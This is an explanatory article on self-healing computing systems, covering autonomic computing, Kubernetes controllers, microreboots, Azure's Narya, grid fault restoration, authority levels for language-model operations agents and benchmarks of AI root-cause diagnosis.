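# Self-healing systems: how far machines can be trusted to diagnose and repair themselves

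## What is a self-healing system?

A self-healing system detects its own failures, diagnoses them, repairs them and verifies its recovery without a new human decision. People still make many decisions in advance by writing the system's policies, choosing which repairs it may attempt and setting its limits. Most of the research concerns computing infrastructure, meaning the servers, networks and programs behind online shops, banks and public services.

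Much of the repair work there falls to on-call engineers, the people who must respond when a system raises an alarm. They work from telemetry, the records that a running system emits about itself: metrics such as memory use, logs of events, and traces that follow a single request from one program to the next. A large service consists of many small programs that call one another, and separate teams release new versions of them on separate schedules. So when a page times out for a customer, the trouble may lie in the program that served it, in another program on which it depends, in a recent release, in a network rule or in automatic retries. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, start from this difficulty in their survey of how AI is entering the work. (AIOps is the trade's name for applying machine learning to IT operations.)

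### Tolerating, scripting and healing

Engineers were building computers that survive faults long before anyone talked about self-healing. They call this fault tolerance, which *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines as avoiding service failures in the presence of faults. One way to do this is masking. If a storage service keeps three copies of every file and a disk fails, readers get one of the other copies and don't notice the failure.

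But masking leaves the dead disk in place, and on its own it can hide a gradual loss of spare parts until the last one fails, as Avižienis and colleagues point out. A self-healing store would detect the dead disk, copy the files onto a new one and check that three copies exist again. The boundary between fault tolerance and self-healing is loose, and the same paper lists the two terms as synonyms. Its definition of maintenance helps to distinguish them. Maintenance requires an external agent, such as a technician with test equipment. The technician and the machine together form a larger system that tolerates its own faults, whereas a self-healing machine does the technician's job itself.

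Self-healing also differs from ordinary automation in who starts it. A Google handbook chapter on the evolution of the company's automation describes five steps by which a company might handle the failure of a master database, the primary copy. At the first step, an engineer moves the work to another location by hand. At the second, an engineer writes a script for this and keeps it in a personal directory. At the third, the database is added to a general script that everybody uses, and at the fourth, it ships with its own script. In steps two to four, the script may do all the work, but somebody has to notice the problem and run it. At the fifth step, the database detects the problem and switches over without human involvement.

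Running without an operator does not by itself make a system self-healing. A server that restarts every night on a timer needs no operator, and the restart may well prevent trouble by clearing whatever has accumulated in memory. But the server restarts whether or not anything is wrong, and nothing checks afterwards whether the restart helped.

### IBM's autonomic computing

The modern idea of self-healing computers owes much to IBM. In March 2001 Paul Horn, its senior vice president of research, proposed "autonomic computing" in a keynote address at Harvard University. Such systems would manage themselves once administrators had given them high-level objectives. He took the name from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious attention. That October, IBM warned in a manifesto that software was becoming too complex for people to run. According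 to *Autonomic Attributes and the Grand Challenge* (2004), as many as 75,000 copies reportedly went out to customers, journalists and researchers.

In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003) divided self-management into four parts: self-configuration, self-optimization, self-healing and self-protection. A self-healing system would detect, diagnose and repair "localized problems" arising from bugs or failures in software and hardware. Failures that cascaded from one component to the next, and that self-healing had not corrected, fell under self-protection.

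Kephart and Chess built everything from one unit, the autonomic element. It consists of a managed element (a printer, a database or a whole application) and an autonomic manager, the software that controls it. The manager runs a loop of four steps around a shared store of knowledge:

1. Monitor: collect data from the managed element and its surroundings.
2. Analyse: work out from the data whether something is wrong, and what.
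3. Plan: choose a response that fits the administrator's objectives.
4. Execute: apply the response to the managed element.

All four steps can draw on the shared knowledge, which includes the system's configuration and the dependencies between its parts. Verification, which the diagram doesn't show as a separate step, happens when the loop repeats and the monitor reads the state that the last action produced.

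Kephart and Chess give the example of an accounting system upgrade. The upgrade installs five new software modules. Within minutes, automatic tests find faulty output in three of them, and the system immediately reverts to its old version, restoring service before it looks for the cause. A component called the problem determiner then obtains a map of which modules depend on which, analyses the log files and infers that one of the three is at fault. It opens a ticket for a human developer, who debugs the module for a future upgrade. Elsewhere, Kephart and Chess describe a system that installs repairs itself, but only by matching its diagnosis to existing patches, and it calls on a human programmer if none fits.

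"The Vision of Autonomic Computing" (2003) predicted that self-managing systems would arrive in stages. Automated functions would at first only collect information for administrators, and later they would suggest courses of action. People would hand over lower-level decisions as the technology improved and they trusted it more. Today's authority levels follow much the same path.

### Fault, failure, symptom and cause

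Zhao and colleagues give an example that shows why the vocabulary needs care. A team releases a new version of a payment service that stores objects in a cache, which holds data in memory for quick reuse, but sets no limit on the cache's size. As memory fills, the program begins to stall while it tries to reclaim space, and calls to it slow down. The checkout service doesn't get answers in time, so it resends its requests, which adds load to the already slow payment service. Eventually response times miss the service-level objective, the performance target set by the operators.

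A fault is a condition that can cause wrong behaviour, in this case the unbounded cache. It exists from release, but Avižienis and colleagues would call it dormant until it produces an error. An error is an incorrect state inside the system, here the overfull memory. A failure occurs when the service departs from what it should deliver, as it does once payments become too slow. The alert an engineer sees is a symptom, and the abandoned orders are the impact. An incident is the whole period in which the service misses its objective or is at credible risk of missing it.

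"Cause" is the hardest of these words to define, since any chain of causes extends back indefinitely. Zhao and colleagues define the root cause as the earliest condition in the investigated chain on which an operator could have acted. In the example, that is the configuration of the release. Some programmer's oversight lies further back, but nobody on call can do anything about it during the incident. The definition also allows more than one root cause. If the checkout service retries too aggressively, its retry settings may count as one alongside the cache.

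Repair can also be either mitigation, which restores service, or a permanent fix, which removes the underlying fault. Restarting the payment service is weak mitigation because the empty cache immediately starts filling again. A rollback to the previous version removes the fault from the running system, but the defective code remains in the company's files, and the next release will bring the fault back unless a developer puts a limit on the cache. Avižienis and colleagues note that maintainers often follow this sequence, isolating a fault with a workaround before they remove it.

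### The stages of an incident

Authors divide an incident into stages differently. Zhao and colleagues list six. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026) lists eight, because it treats planning, approval and verification as separate stages. Seven are enough to follow the payment incident from start to finish, with planning and approval counted as part of repair. The details below go somewhat beyond the published example.

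Detection establishes that something is abnormal, when it started and how severe it is. For example, a monitor may raise an alert when response times become abnormal. Engineers judge detectors by how many real problems they catch, how often they raise false alarms and how long they take to detect a problem.

Triage groups related alerts into an incident and assigns it an owner. The slow payment service has probably also set off alarms in checkout and the order queue. If three teams each receive one alert and treat it as their own problem, none of them has the evidence to connect the alerts.

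Localization ranks the likely locations of the cause. The component with the most obvious symptoms may not be the source of the problem. For example, checkout may produce errors and a flood of requests while the payment service only looks slow. Traces help because they show that the requests spend their time waiting for the payment service.

Diagnosis means establishing which component failed and how. Here, the payment service is at fault, but the cause is still unknown. If a surge of shoppers were the cause, the number of distinct orders should have risen along with the number of requests. It has stayed flat, which suggests that the extra requests are retries. Memory use has also climbed steadily since the release. The change record and the memory graph together support the cache explanation, and there is little evidence for a surge.

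The system then repairs itself with a restart or a rollback. The choice also affects the investigation, because either repair changes the evidence as well as the service. A restart, for example, erases the contents of memory, which might have shown what was filling it.

During verification, the system checks whether the service has recovered, rather than whether the command ran. After the rollback, the deployment tool may report success within a minute while thousands of delayed payments and repeated requests are still waiting, so a system that relied on that report would close the incident too early. Zhao and colleagues count recovery as complete only when response times meet the objective again and the downstream queues have returned to an acceptable state.

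Learning changes what happens next time. The team might add a test that rejects any release whose cache can grow without limit, or a monitor for memory growth after each deployment. Zhao and colleagues count something as learning only if a verified outcome changes later observation, investigation or repair, so looking up old incidents during a new one does not qualify.

### Language-model agents and levels of authority

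For a familiar fault, engineers can write every step in advance as fixed rules. The payment incident is harder because each finding determines where to look next. A language-model agent can help here. It is a program in which a large language model (the technology behind chatbots) chooses each query or action using the results of earlier ones. Eshun and colleagues recommend using fixed rules for known failures and an agent for incidents whose diagnosis depends on context.

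Zhao and colleagues put the agent's choice at time $t$ into a formula. With its six inputs gathered into three, it reads

$$d_t \sim \pi(E_t, K_t, R)$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's way of choosing. $E_t$ is the state of the investigation: everything observed so far, the map of dependencies and the causes still under consideration. $K_t$ is operational knowledge such as written procedures, and $R$ covers the agent's tools together with the policies and permissions that bind it. The decision $d_t$ may be a query, a test, an action, a call for human help or a decision to stop. If it is an action, it must belong to a set that the agent may carry out without a new human decision. Further evidence can make the agent surer of the cause, but it cannot enlarge that set.

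Google uses an agent of this kind called AI Operator, which Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues present in *AI in SRE* as a first responder to alerts. (SRE is site reliability engineering, Google's discipline of running services.) AI Operator follows all four of IBM's steps. It investigates several possibilities in parallel and selects a mitigation. After the mitigation, it waits for a set period. The loop ends if the alert clears; otherwise, the agent investigates again and forms a new plan. It hands the incident and its notes to a person when it cannot find the cause or the situation falls outside its safe limits.

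Such an agent's operational authority is what it may do to a running service without a new human decision. Zhao and colleagues distinguish five levels of this authority.

| Level | What the system may do | What people do | In the payment incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: offline analysis | Score or rank the data it receives | Interpret the result and act | Ranks the payment service as the chief suspect |
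| L1: advice | Retrieve, summarize, explain, recommend | Select the evidence and carry out any action | Recommends a rollback |
| L2: read-only investigation | Choose and run its own queries | Approve conclusions and all changes | Retrieves the memory graph and release record, then reports the cache |
| L3: approved action | Prepare a limited action, or execute it once approved | Authorize the change | Prepares the rollback and runs it after an engineer agrees |
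| L4: pre-approved autonomous action | Detect, investigate and execute reversible actions approved in advance | Set the policy and review exceptions | Rolls back, checks the queues, and alerts an engineer if they do not clear |

Only L4 meets the definition of self-healing, because at L3 a person still authorizes the change. Even at L4, the system can act only within an action envelope, which is a fixed set of actions, targets and limits. Zhao and colleagues also require a trial on a small part of the service, a check of the outcome and a switch that stops everything.

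The labels are not standard, which causes confusion. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also number Google's levels L0 to L4, but Google's L2 includes actions that a human has approved, and its L3 covers actions taken without approval in well-defined situations. Those correspond roughly to L3 and L4 in the table. Google's L4 is for systems that can manage an unfamiliar incident through several steps, changing their approach as results come in.

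A system's authority is also separate from its ability. A small controller that can only restart a crashed program may hold L4 authority without being able to diagnose anything unfamiliar, because engineers did the diagnosis when they wrote its rule. An agent that could explain the whole payment incident, from the cache to the abandoned orders, remains at L2 if it has read-only access.

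## Which faults do machines already repair without asking?

Machines already restart crashed programs and route electricity around damaged lines without anyone approving each repair (L4). Most of these controllers never identify the cause of a fault. They still work because, for a large class of faults, the right first response is the same whatever the cause.

### Kubernetes and the declared state

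Kubernetes is an open-source system that runs programs across a cluster of machines. Each program runs in a container, which packages it with the files it needs. Kubernetes groups containers into pods, often with one container in each, and assigns each pod to a machine, called a node.

Engineers who use Kubernetes declare a desired state, such as three running copies of the checkout program, instead of starting each program by hand on a chosen machine. A controller, a small program that runs in an endless loop, checks the current state against the desired one and acts on any difference. Kubernetes' *Controllers* page compares it to a thermostat, which turns the heating on or off depending on the difference between the set temperature and the actual one.

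Suppose a node running one of three copies of the checkout service loses power. After a timeout, Kubernetes marks the pods on that node for deletion. The controller now counts only two copies, so it requests another pod through the cluster's central interface. A scheduler assigns the new pod to a healthy node, and the kubelet, an agent on that node, starts the container. On its next pass, the controller counts three copies and makes no further changes.

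No step in this loop establishes why the node died. A burnt-out power supply and a loose cable produce the same count, so they trigger the same response. The method assumes that copies are interchangeable, which Zhao and colleagues point out is not true of every kind of service.

A program can hang while its process stays alive, for instance when two parts of it each wait for the other to finish, and this is harder to detect than a dead node. Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes* describes health checks that deal with this. By default, the kubelet runs the liveness check every ten seconds and restarts the container after three failures in a row, so it catches a hung program within about half a minute. If the readiness check fails, Kubernetes stops sending requests to the pod but leaves it running. A startup check delays the other two while a slow program loads, since the kubelet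 might otherwise kill it before it had finished starting.

Engineers have to choose what each check tests. If the checkout service's database goes down, the readiness check should fail because checkout can only return errors, but the liveness check should still pass because restarting checkout won't fix the database. A web check can also miss faults, because it passes on any response code from 200 to 399. A page that loads promptly but shows the wrong prices counts as healthy.

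Taking a pod out of traffic is a form of failover, which means shifting work from a failed component to a working one. Failover can also involve stored data. According to the Kubernetes overview of self-healing, if a node fails, Kubernetes can reattach its storage volume to a new pod on another node, but a volume that itself becomes unavailable may need separate recovery steps.

### Restart first, diagnose later

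The idea of restarting before anyone has found the cause is older than Kubernetes. Brown and Patterson (2001), in *Embracing Failure*, argued that failures of hardware, software and people are inevitable, and that designers should therefore put their effort into recovery. This became recovery-oriented computing, a joint project of Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley. Fox (2002), in *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing*, gave the case for it in one equation:

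$$A = \frac{MTTF}{MTTF + MTTR}$$

Availability ($A$) is the share of time a system works. It depends on the mean time to failure ($MTTF$) and the mean time to recovery ($MTTR$). A system that fails every 1,000 hours and takes an hour to recover is available 99.9% of the time. Engineers can raise that to 99.99% by making failures ten times rarer or by cutting recovery to six minutes.

Fox thought the second route had been neglected, and he preferred it for practical reasons. Recovery time is easier to measure. Disk makers at the time quoted a mean time to failure of 120 years, which few customers could check, whereas anyone can time a recovery. Short outages also annoy fewer people. eBay had a 280-minute outage in April 2002, and Fox calculated that one six-minute outage a week would have given the same availability without making the news. That argument is weaker for a service whose users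 lose work at every interruption.

A restart is the simplest fast recovery. *Microreboot* (Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues, 2004) explains why it fixes so many failures of unknown cause. Many of the bugs that survive testing depend on rare timing or on resources that a program fails to release. Restarting reclaims those resources and returns the program to its starting state, which is often the state its developers understand and test best. It also doesn't depend on the broken program working correctly. Often there is no alternative, since up to 80% of the bugs that appear in production have no fix available when they occur.

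But a full restart interrupts everyone and can lose data held only in memory. Candea and colleagues therefore restarted single components, which they called microrebooting. This is safe only if the components are small, loosely connected, and keep all important data in separate stores such as a database. Callers must also be able to repeat a request that arrives while a component is down. If a restart interrupts a bid, for example, the database undoes the unfinished transaction and the caller repeats the user's request.

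Companies would not share their own applications, so the team adapted Rice University's imitation of eBay and injected faults while simulated customers browsed and bid. Microreboots fixed most of the failures that full reboots fixed, about ten times faster and with about a tenth of the lost work. The team had rebuilt the prototype to suit the method, so the result is weak evidence about older software that mixes its data with its program logic.

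When restarts are quick and cause little disruption, a system can also act on weaker evidence of a fault. It can try a restart at the first hint of trouble, tolerate some false alarms, and move on to something more drastic if the restart doesn't help. *Improving Availability with Recursive Microreboots* (Candea, Cutler and Fox, 2004) describes a procedure that recovers the smallest plausible set of components first and widens the set if that doesn't work. Fox reports that partial restarts of this kind made a satellite ground station recover three to four times faster.

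### Narya: learning which repair works

Large clouds are harder to repair because they have several possible fixes and must choose one before the cause is known. Finding the root cause can take hours or even days, according to *Deoxys* (2024), a paper on unhealthy machines in the cloud. Microsoft addressed this with Narya, a service in its Azure cloud that Levy, Yao and colleagues (2020) present in *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions*. Azure rents out virtual machines (VMs), which are software computers that share a physical node. Narya predicts which nodes are about to fail and tries to protect the VMs on them.

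Levy and colleagues illustrate the value of acting early with a node that a predictor had given a 70% chance of failing. Nobody acted on the warning, and about 31 hours later the node crashed and took 17 VMs offline. The controller failed to restart it and recreated the VMs on another node about 74 minutes after the crash. Technicians later suspected a faulty disk.

Narya predicts failures using 51 fixed rules written by experts and a machine-learning model. One rule, for example, flags a node after two internal processor errors within 30 days. The model predicts failures within the next seven days from disk, memory and operating-system records, along with failed attempts to create VMs. Its median warning was 2.44 days. Across the rules and the model, about 79% of flagged nodes had the suspected fault, and the predictors caught about 51% of the failures they were meant to catch. Because some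 alarms are false, Narya needs repairs that do little harm to a healthy node.

| Action | What happens to the node | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Receives new VMs only if necessary | None directly |
| Mark unallocatable | Receives no new VMs, for seven days by default | None directly, but Azure has less spare capacity |
| Live migration | Running VMs move to other nodes | A brief pause; some VMs cannot move this way |
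| Soft reboot | The host operating system reloads and keeps the VMs' state | A brief pause |
| Service healing | The controller disconnects the VMs and moves them to healthy nodes | An interruption |
| Human investigation | Shuts down and goes to diagnostics | An interruption for any VM still on it |

Narya either does nothing or chooses a sequence of these actions that engineers defined in advance. One sequence blocks new VMs, migrates the existing ones and sends the node to diagnostics. Another starts the same way but returns the node to service if it has not failed by the end of the waiting period.

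Narya runs experiments on the live cloud to find out which sequence is best for a given warning. In its simpler mode, an A/B test, it divides the flagged nodes at random among the candidate actions and counts the VM interruptions that follow. A node always stays with the same action, because a disk that was failing last week is probably still failing this week. Once one action is significantly better, Narya applies it to every node with that warning. Reaching that point took between 12 and 140 days, with a median of 29.5, and many nodes received the worse action in the meantime.

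The second mode, a multi-armed bandit, shifts towards the better action as evidence arrives. For each action $a$, Narya keeps a probability distribution for its cost $\theta_a$, the number of interruptions to expect per node, and draws a random value from it:

$$\theta_a \sim \Gamma\left(1+\sum_i w_i c_i,\; 1+\sum_i w_i\right)$$

The sums run over past nodes that received the action. $c_i$ is the number of interruptions that followed, and $w_i$ is a weight that shrinks as the observation ages, almost to nothing after three months. The average of the distribution is its first term divided by its second. Narya picks the action with the lowest draw. Suppose 20 recent nodes received action A and had 10 interruptions in total, while 2 received action B and had 2. Ignoring the weights, A's draws centre on 11/21, or about 0.5, and B's on 3/3, or 1. But B's draws vary widely because they are based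 on only 2 nodes, so B sometimes has the lower draw and gets another trial.

Engineers also limit the bandit. They forbid some actions for some faults, cap how many nodes Narya can treat at once, and usually reserve 5% to 10% of decisions for exploration. In simulations of one experiment without these safeguards, the bandit settled on a single action in 27% of runs, and in some of those runs that action was the worst available.

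Engineers had hoped that soft reboots would help nodes with a certain disk-controller error, but all 51 attempts in the experiments failed because the nodes did not meet the preconditions. For an input/output timeout, doing nothing seemed slightly better than blocking and migrating until late March 2020, when the results reversed. The bandit algorithm then switched to blocking and migrating, though the engineers never identified what had changed.

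Narya had been in production for 15 months when Levy and colleagues published their results. They estimate that in March 2020 it cut interruptions from the hardware-related failures it targets by 26.2% compared with the fixed policy it replaced, and that always choosing the best available action would have cut them by 35.4%. Across other months, Narya's reduction mostly stayed between 20% and 40%. This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, because it comes from randomized trials on a working cloud, where engineers had tuned the old policy for years. But the size of the reduction also depends on how badly the old policy would have performed. In July 2020, a firmware update made one rule flag many healthy nodes, and the apparent reduction jumped because the old policy would have handled them badly. Levy and colleagues corrected for this, reasoning that engineers would have noticed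 and changed the old policy.

People also review the experiments and watch customers' support tickets for harm that a count of interruptions misses. Azure has since folded Narya's methods into a wider system, in operation since 2024. In *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*, Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues credit that system with a further cut of over 36% in reboots. This is the company's own figure, and their post does not explain how they calculated it. Technicians still replace broken parts, and a customer whose VM cannot migrate automatically gets a notice to redeploy it by a deadline.

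### Restoring power around a fault

Electricity companies use the same approach on local distribution lines, where it is called fault location, isolation and service restoration. When a tree falls on a line, a circuit breaker cuts the power to protect the equipment, and every customer on the line loses power, including those far from the tree. Sensors along the line record which switches carried the surge of current. On a line fed from one end, the fault must lie between the last switch that carried the surge and the first that did not.

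The control system opens the switches on either side of the damaged section and closes the breaker again, which restores power to customers between the substation and the fault. If a neighbouring line has enough spare capacity, the system also closes a switch that connects it to the customers beyond the fault. Customers on the damaged section wait for a repair crew.

The US Department of Energy evaluated these systems at utilities that had received federal grants to modernize their grids. In *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014), it reported that they reduced the number of customers who lost power by up to 45%, and the total minutes customers spent without it by up to 51%. These are large reductions for systems that don't repair physical damage, but they are upper figures, so a typical outage may have improved less. They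 also depend on an estimate of what would have happened without the switching.

### Why narrow repair works

All these systems choose from a short list of actions whose consequences engineers worked out beforehand. A Kubernetes controller can create a pod, and a grid controller can open or close particular switches. Neither can take an action outside its list, so a bad diagnosis can do only limited damage.

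Mistakes also do little harm, sometimes because the system can reverse them. A switch can open again and a node can return to service. A restarted program permanently loses what it held in memory, but the restart is safe when that memory contained nothing important, which is why Candea and colleagues insisted on separate data stores. The harm is small because of years of earlier design work, which a controller cannot replace when a fault occurs.

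The outcome also has to be something a machine can measure, such as the number of running copies, the voltage on a line or the count of interrupted VMs. Quick feedback helps, since a failed restart shows up within seconds and the system can try something else. Narya has to wait 10 to 30 days to see the full effect of an action, but it can still learn because Azure supplies a steady stream of similar cases, with hundreds to thousands of repair requests a day. A company that sees a given failure twice a year could not learn this way.

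### When restarts hide a growing fault

Repairing without a diagnosis may leave the fault in place. Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* describes a partial defence against endless restarts. After repeated crashes, the kubelet waits 10 seconds before the next restart, then 20, then 40, up to a limit of five minutes. The pod's status changes to "CrashLoopBackOff", so engineers can see that restarting isn't working. A sample listing on the same page shows a pod with 200 restarts in two days and nine hours, or about one every 17 minutes.

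A slower fault can escape this defence, because the kubelet resets the delay once a container has run for ten minutes without trouble. Suppose the payment service's unbounded cache takes six hours to fill the memory. Each time the container crashes, it restarts at once and runs for hours, so the delay never builds up. Customers see a few failed payments at each crash, but the service looks healthy in between. If sales double, the memory may fill in three hours. The crashes come closer together as sales grow, until on a busy day several copies fail at once and the remaining copies have to carry their load.

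Fox saw periodic restarts more favourably, as a way to clear leaked memory before it causes a failure. He is probably right about small, steady leaks in software that nobody can fix yet. Restarts become a problem when the leak grows and they remove the pressure to look for it. Candea and colleagues recommend diagnosing later, which only helps if somebody does it. Narya usually includes this step, sending a suspect node to diagnostics once its VMs have left. For a leaking program, a team can get much the same effect by saving a copy of the program's memory before each restart and alerting a developer when restarts become more frequent.

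## How well can AI systems find the cause of a failure?

AI systems have become good at finding which component caused a failure. In a 2026 test on cases from eight public datasets, the best system named the right component on its first attempt almost nine times out of ten. AI systems do worse on tests where they must also identify what went wrong inside the component, and engineers who use them on live services still see them mistake a side effect for a cause.

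### Diagnosis by formula

Researchers first automated diagnosis with statistics. The simplest methods measure how far each metric has moved from its normal value. One of them, NSigma, computes

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $x$ is the metric's value during the incident, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its mean and standard deviation beforehand. It then ranks the metrics by their largest $z$. If the payment service's memory use normally averages 40%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, a reading of 60% gives a $z$ of 10 and puts the service near the top of the list. The method works when a fault shows on the culprit's own metrics, as a memory leak does. It goes wrong when the culprit stays quiet and its neighbours react.

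Causal methods try to distinguish the faulty component from those around it by working out which component affected which. Some start from a map of which services call one another, while others, called causal discovery methods, infer the map from telemetry. Granger causality, for instance, draws an arrow from one metric to another if the first metric's past values improve forecasts of the second.

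An incident rarely supplies enough data for causal-discovery methods. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) used half-hour windows with one reading a minute, or about 30 values per metric. When a slowdown spreads within seconds, the affected metrics change in the same minute, so the data cannot show which changed first. Gopal and Krishnan tested four causal-discovery methods and even specified which kind of metric each should examine. All four ranked the cause among their top three candidates less often than a simple rule that picked the largest anomalies.

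### How an agent investigates

A language-model agent investigates a failure by forming hypotheses and testing them against the telemetry. In this approach, called ReAct, the agent alternates between reasoning and acting. *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis* (2024) recommends it for diagnosis because the agent can change course after each result instead of following a long plan made at the start.

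*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how several methods handle the same incident, which shows how useful this flexibility is. An online shop's cart service depends on an inventory service. The Kubernetes object that routes calls to inventory no longer pointed to any pods, so every call from cart failed with "connection refused". Inventory logged no errors because no requests reached it. The errors all appeared in cart and the web pages that depend on it.

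One of the agents could search the telemetry with database queries. After finding out which tables existed, it counted failing calls by service, which made cart look like the most likely cause. It then searched the logs for error messages and found 1,291 lines in which cart could not connect to inventory. That suggested cart was failing because of inventory. If so, inventory's traffic should have collapsed when the fault began, so the agent checked. Inventory had been handling about 1,450 requests a minute, but it received 109 in the first 30 seconds of the fault and then none. The agent looked at inventory's logs and its place in the system, and named it as the cause at step 31.

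NSigma failed to identify inventory as the cause. It gives high scores only to metrics that rise, and inventory's request count had fallen, so it ranked that metric second to last out of 373. An older agent called mABC did little better. It always starts at the alert and follows the chain of calls down, checking the calls each service receives. Inventory was no longer receiving any, so mABC stopped at cart.

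An agent must give an answer in a benchmark, but on a live service it can instead hand the problem over to a person, which is the better choice when the evidence fits two explanations equally well.

### Scores on diagnosis benchmarks

Bi and colleagues built a benchmark called RCAtlas from 90 cases in eight public datasets. Each method receives the telemetry, the time window of the incident and a list of components, and returns a ranked list of possible causes. The score is the share of cases in which the top-ranked cause is correct.

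| Method | How it chooses what to examine | First suspect correct |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent | The model writes its own analysis code | 77.2% |
| Database agent | The model writes its own queries | 72.8% |
| Single call | Fixed rules select the evidence and the model reads it once | 65.3% |
| Flow-of-Action | The program selects a written procedure | 53.3% |
| NSigma | Formula | 38.9% |
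| CIRCA, a causal method | Formula and a causal graph | 17.8% |
| mABC | The program walks down the chain of calls | 15.6% |
| Random guess | None | 5.5% |

The language-model figures are averages over three mid-priced models, except those for Codex and mABC, which ran on only two. With a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, Codex reached 87.0%. Speed and price are no longer much of an obstacle. The database agent, also using GPT-6.1 Sol, took 45 seconds per case and got 85.6% right in one run. Codex matched that score on a cheaper model for about five cents a case.

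The stronger model was also more consistent. Bi and colleagues ran each case three times. With the weaker GPT-6 Luna, both agents were inconsistent on about a third of the cases, solving them in some runs but not in others. With Sol, that share fell to 7–8%. Letting a model reason for longer helped far less than using the stronger model, adding 2 to 4 points while the investigation took up to four times as long.

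These scores somewhat overstate the agents' ability to find causes. The researchers removed cases with contradictory labels, several faults at once or no visible evidence. They also told each method when the incident happened and asked only for the faulty component. In the payment incident, "payment service" would count as correct without any mention of the cache.

OpenRCA, a more demanding benchmark from 2025, contains 335 failures from a bank, a telecom company and an online marketplace, with over 68 GB of telemetry. Depending on the question, a system must identify one or more of the component at fault, the reason for the failure, and the time it began to within a minute. It fails the case if any requested part is wrong. The best system in the original paper solved 11.34% of cases. According to Gopal and Krishnan, the strongest later system, RCAFlow, scored 34% to 47% across the three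 datasets. RCAFlow used a file of expert rules, and without it the scores fell to between 10% and 16%.

*ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reported that agents resolved only 11.4% of the reliability-engineering scenarios in IBM's benchmark of the same name. The model-testing company Artificial Analysis later worked with IBM on a version that tests only diagnosis. The best model scored 47% when that version launched in May 2026, according to Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page now lists GPT-5.6 Sol first, at 56.2%.

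That figure doesn't mean that the model fails to find the cause in nearly half of the incidents, because ITBench-AA punishes extra suspects. An agent that misses any true cause scores zero. An agent that finds them all scores

$$\frac{\text{true causes named}}{\text{all components named}}$$

so one that names the real cause and one innocent component gets 50%. This is a sensible rule, since somebody has to act on the list. It also exposes a common weakness. In the launch results, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took an average of 83 turns per incident and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 took 31 turns and scored 46%. Models that kept investigating tended to add symptoms that had merely occurred at the same time.

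Researchers create most of the failures in these benchmarks by deliberately breaking a demonstration system and recording what happens, so they know the cause of each one. Zhao and colleagues accept such results as evidence of which method is more accurate, but not of how any method will perform when a service fails on its own. Some older test sets are also too easy. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) warns that they may have made diagnosis methods look better than they are. It offers a harder set of 1,430 failures, selected from 9,152 injected faults.

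### Do written procedures help?

Most companies have written procedures for known kinds of incident. Flow-of-Action (2025) makes an agent follow such procedures, and reports that it located the root cause in 64.01% of cases, compared with 35.50% for a ReAct agent without them.

Bi and colleagues found the opposite. In their test, Flow-of-Action scored 53.3%, while the database agent, which is a ReAct agent, scored 72.8%. Following a procedure hurt the diagnosis in the inventory incident. The program selected a general procedure that had no step for reading logs, so the agent missed the refused connections and wrongly identified cart as the cause.

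The two results are not directly comparable. In the original work, the alert stated the type of fault, and the program used it to select a procedure. Bi and colleagues withheld the type because it would have given away part of the answer. They also had to rebuild the agent and write its procedures themselves, since its developers had released no code. They used only models from 2026, and procedures may well have helped the weaker models of 2025, which were more likely to go wrong without them.

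In a more controlled test of a procedure, Gopal and Krishnan gave the same model the same evidence and tools, with and without instructions to work through five fixed steps. The model solved 11 cases with the steps and 22 without them. The difference was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for running several tests, so it is only weak evidence, but it is consistent with the RCAtlas result. Bi and colleagues suggest offering procedures to the model as optional guidance.

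### Right answers on weak evidence

An agent can also name the right component for a bad reason, for example because that component often fails or its name appears in an error message. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) points out that a benchmark that checks only the final answer cannot distinguish this from a real diagnosis. Its 400 cases therefore also score agents on whether they consulted the key evidence.

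OpenRCA 2.0 (2026) has 500 cases and labels the steps by which each fault spread. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenRCA 2.0's main result, that agents identified a correct service 76.0% of the time but followed a verified path from cause to symptom only 61.5% of the time. The gap matters for self-healing because the choice of repair depends on how the fault caused the failure. Engineers also have little reason to trust a diagnosis without an explanation.

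Lu and colleagues collected 5,000 investigations by AI agents to study how they diagnose failures. In the wrong diagnoses, the agent had left out evidence, misread it, or drawn a conclusion that nothing supported. In one investigation, the agent reached the faulty service at step 37 and spent four steps there without looking at its metrics. It then went back to the service showing the symptom and blamed that one instead. Agents also did worse when the fault had passed through more services before anyone noticed it.

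### Reports from live services

Companies that run these agents on their own services have begun to publish accounts of them. These accounts are self-reported, and the companies often sell the product they describe, but the accounts cover real incidents, which the benchmarks mostly do not.

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes a failure in the service behind Kiro, Amazon's coding assistant. An alarm went off early one Sunday morning, when a model's answers began to stall halfway through. An AI agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. It recommended a next step and linked each claim to the query behind it, so an engineer only had to decide what to do.

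The diagnosis gave two possible causes, a bug or the way the service was adding capacity, and left the engineer to work out which was right. That is still useful at that hour, but it would not count as solved under OpenRCA's standards.

In a more impressive case from the same team, an alarm suggested that a new model had run out of capacity everywhere. The agent matched each error to the record of where the request had gone, and found that 96.5% of the errors came from just two of the isolated groups of servers. The cause was uneven quotas, which led the team to a bug in another system. Somarouthu says an engineer could have done the same work, but not on a weekend night across dozens of accounts.

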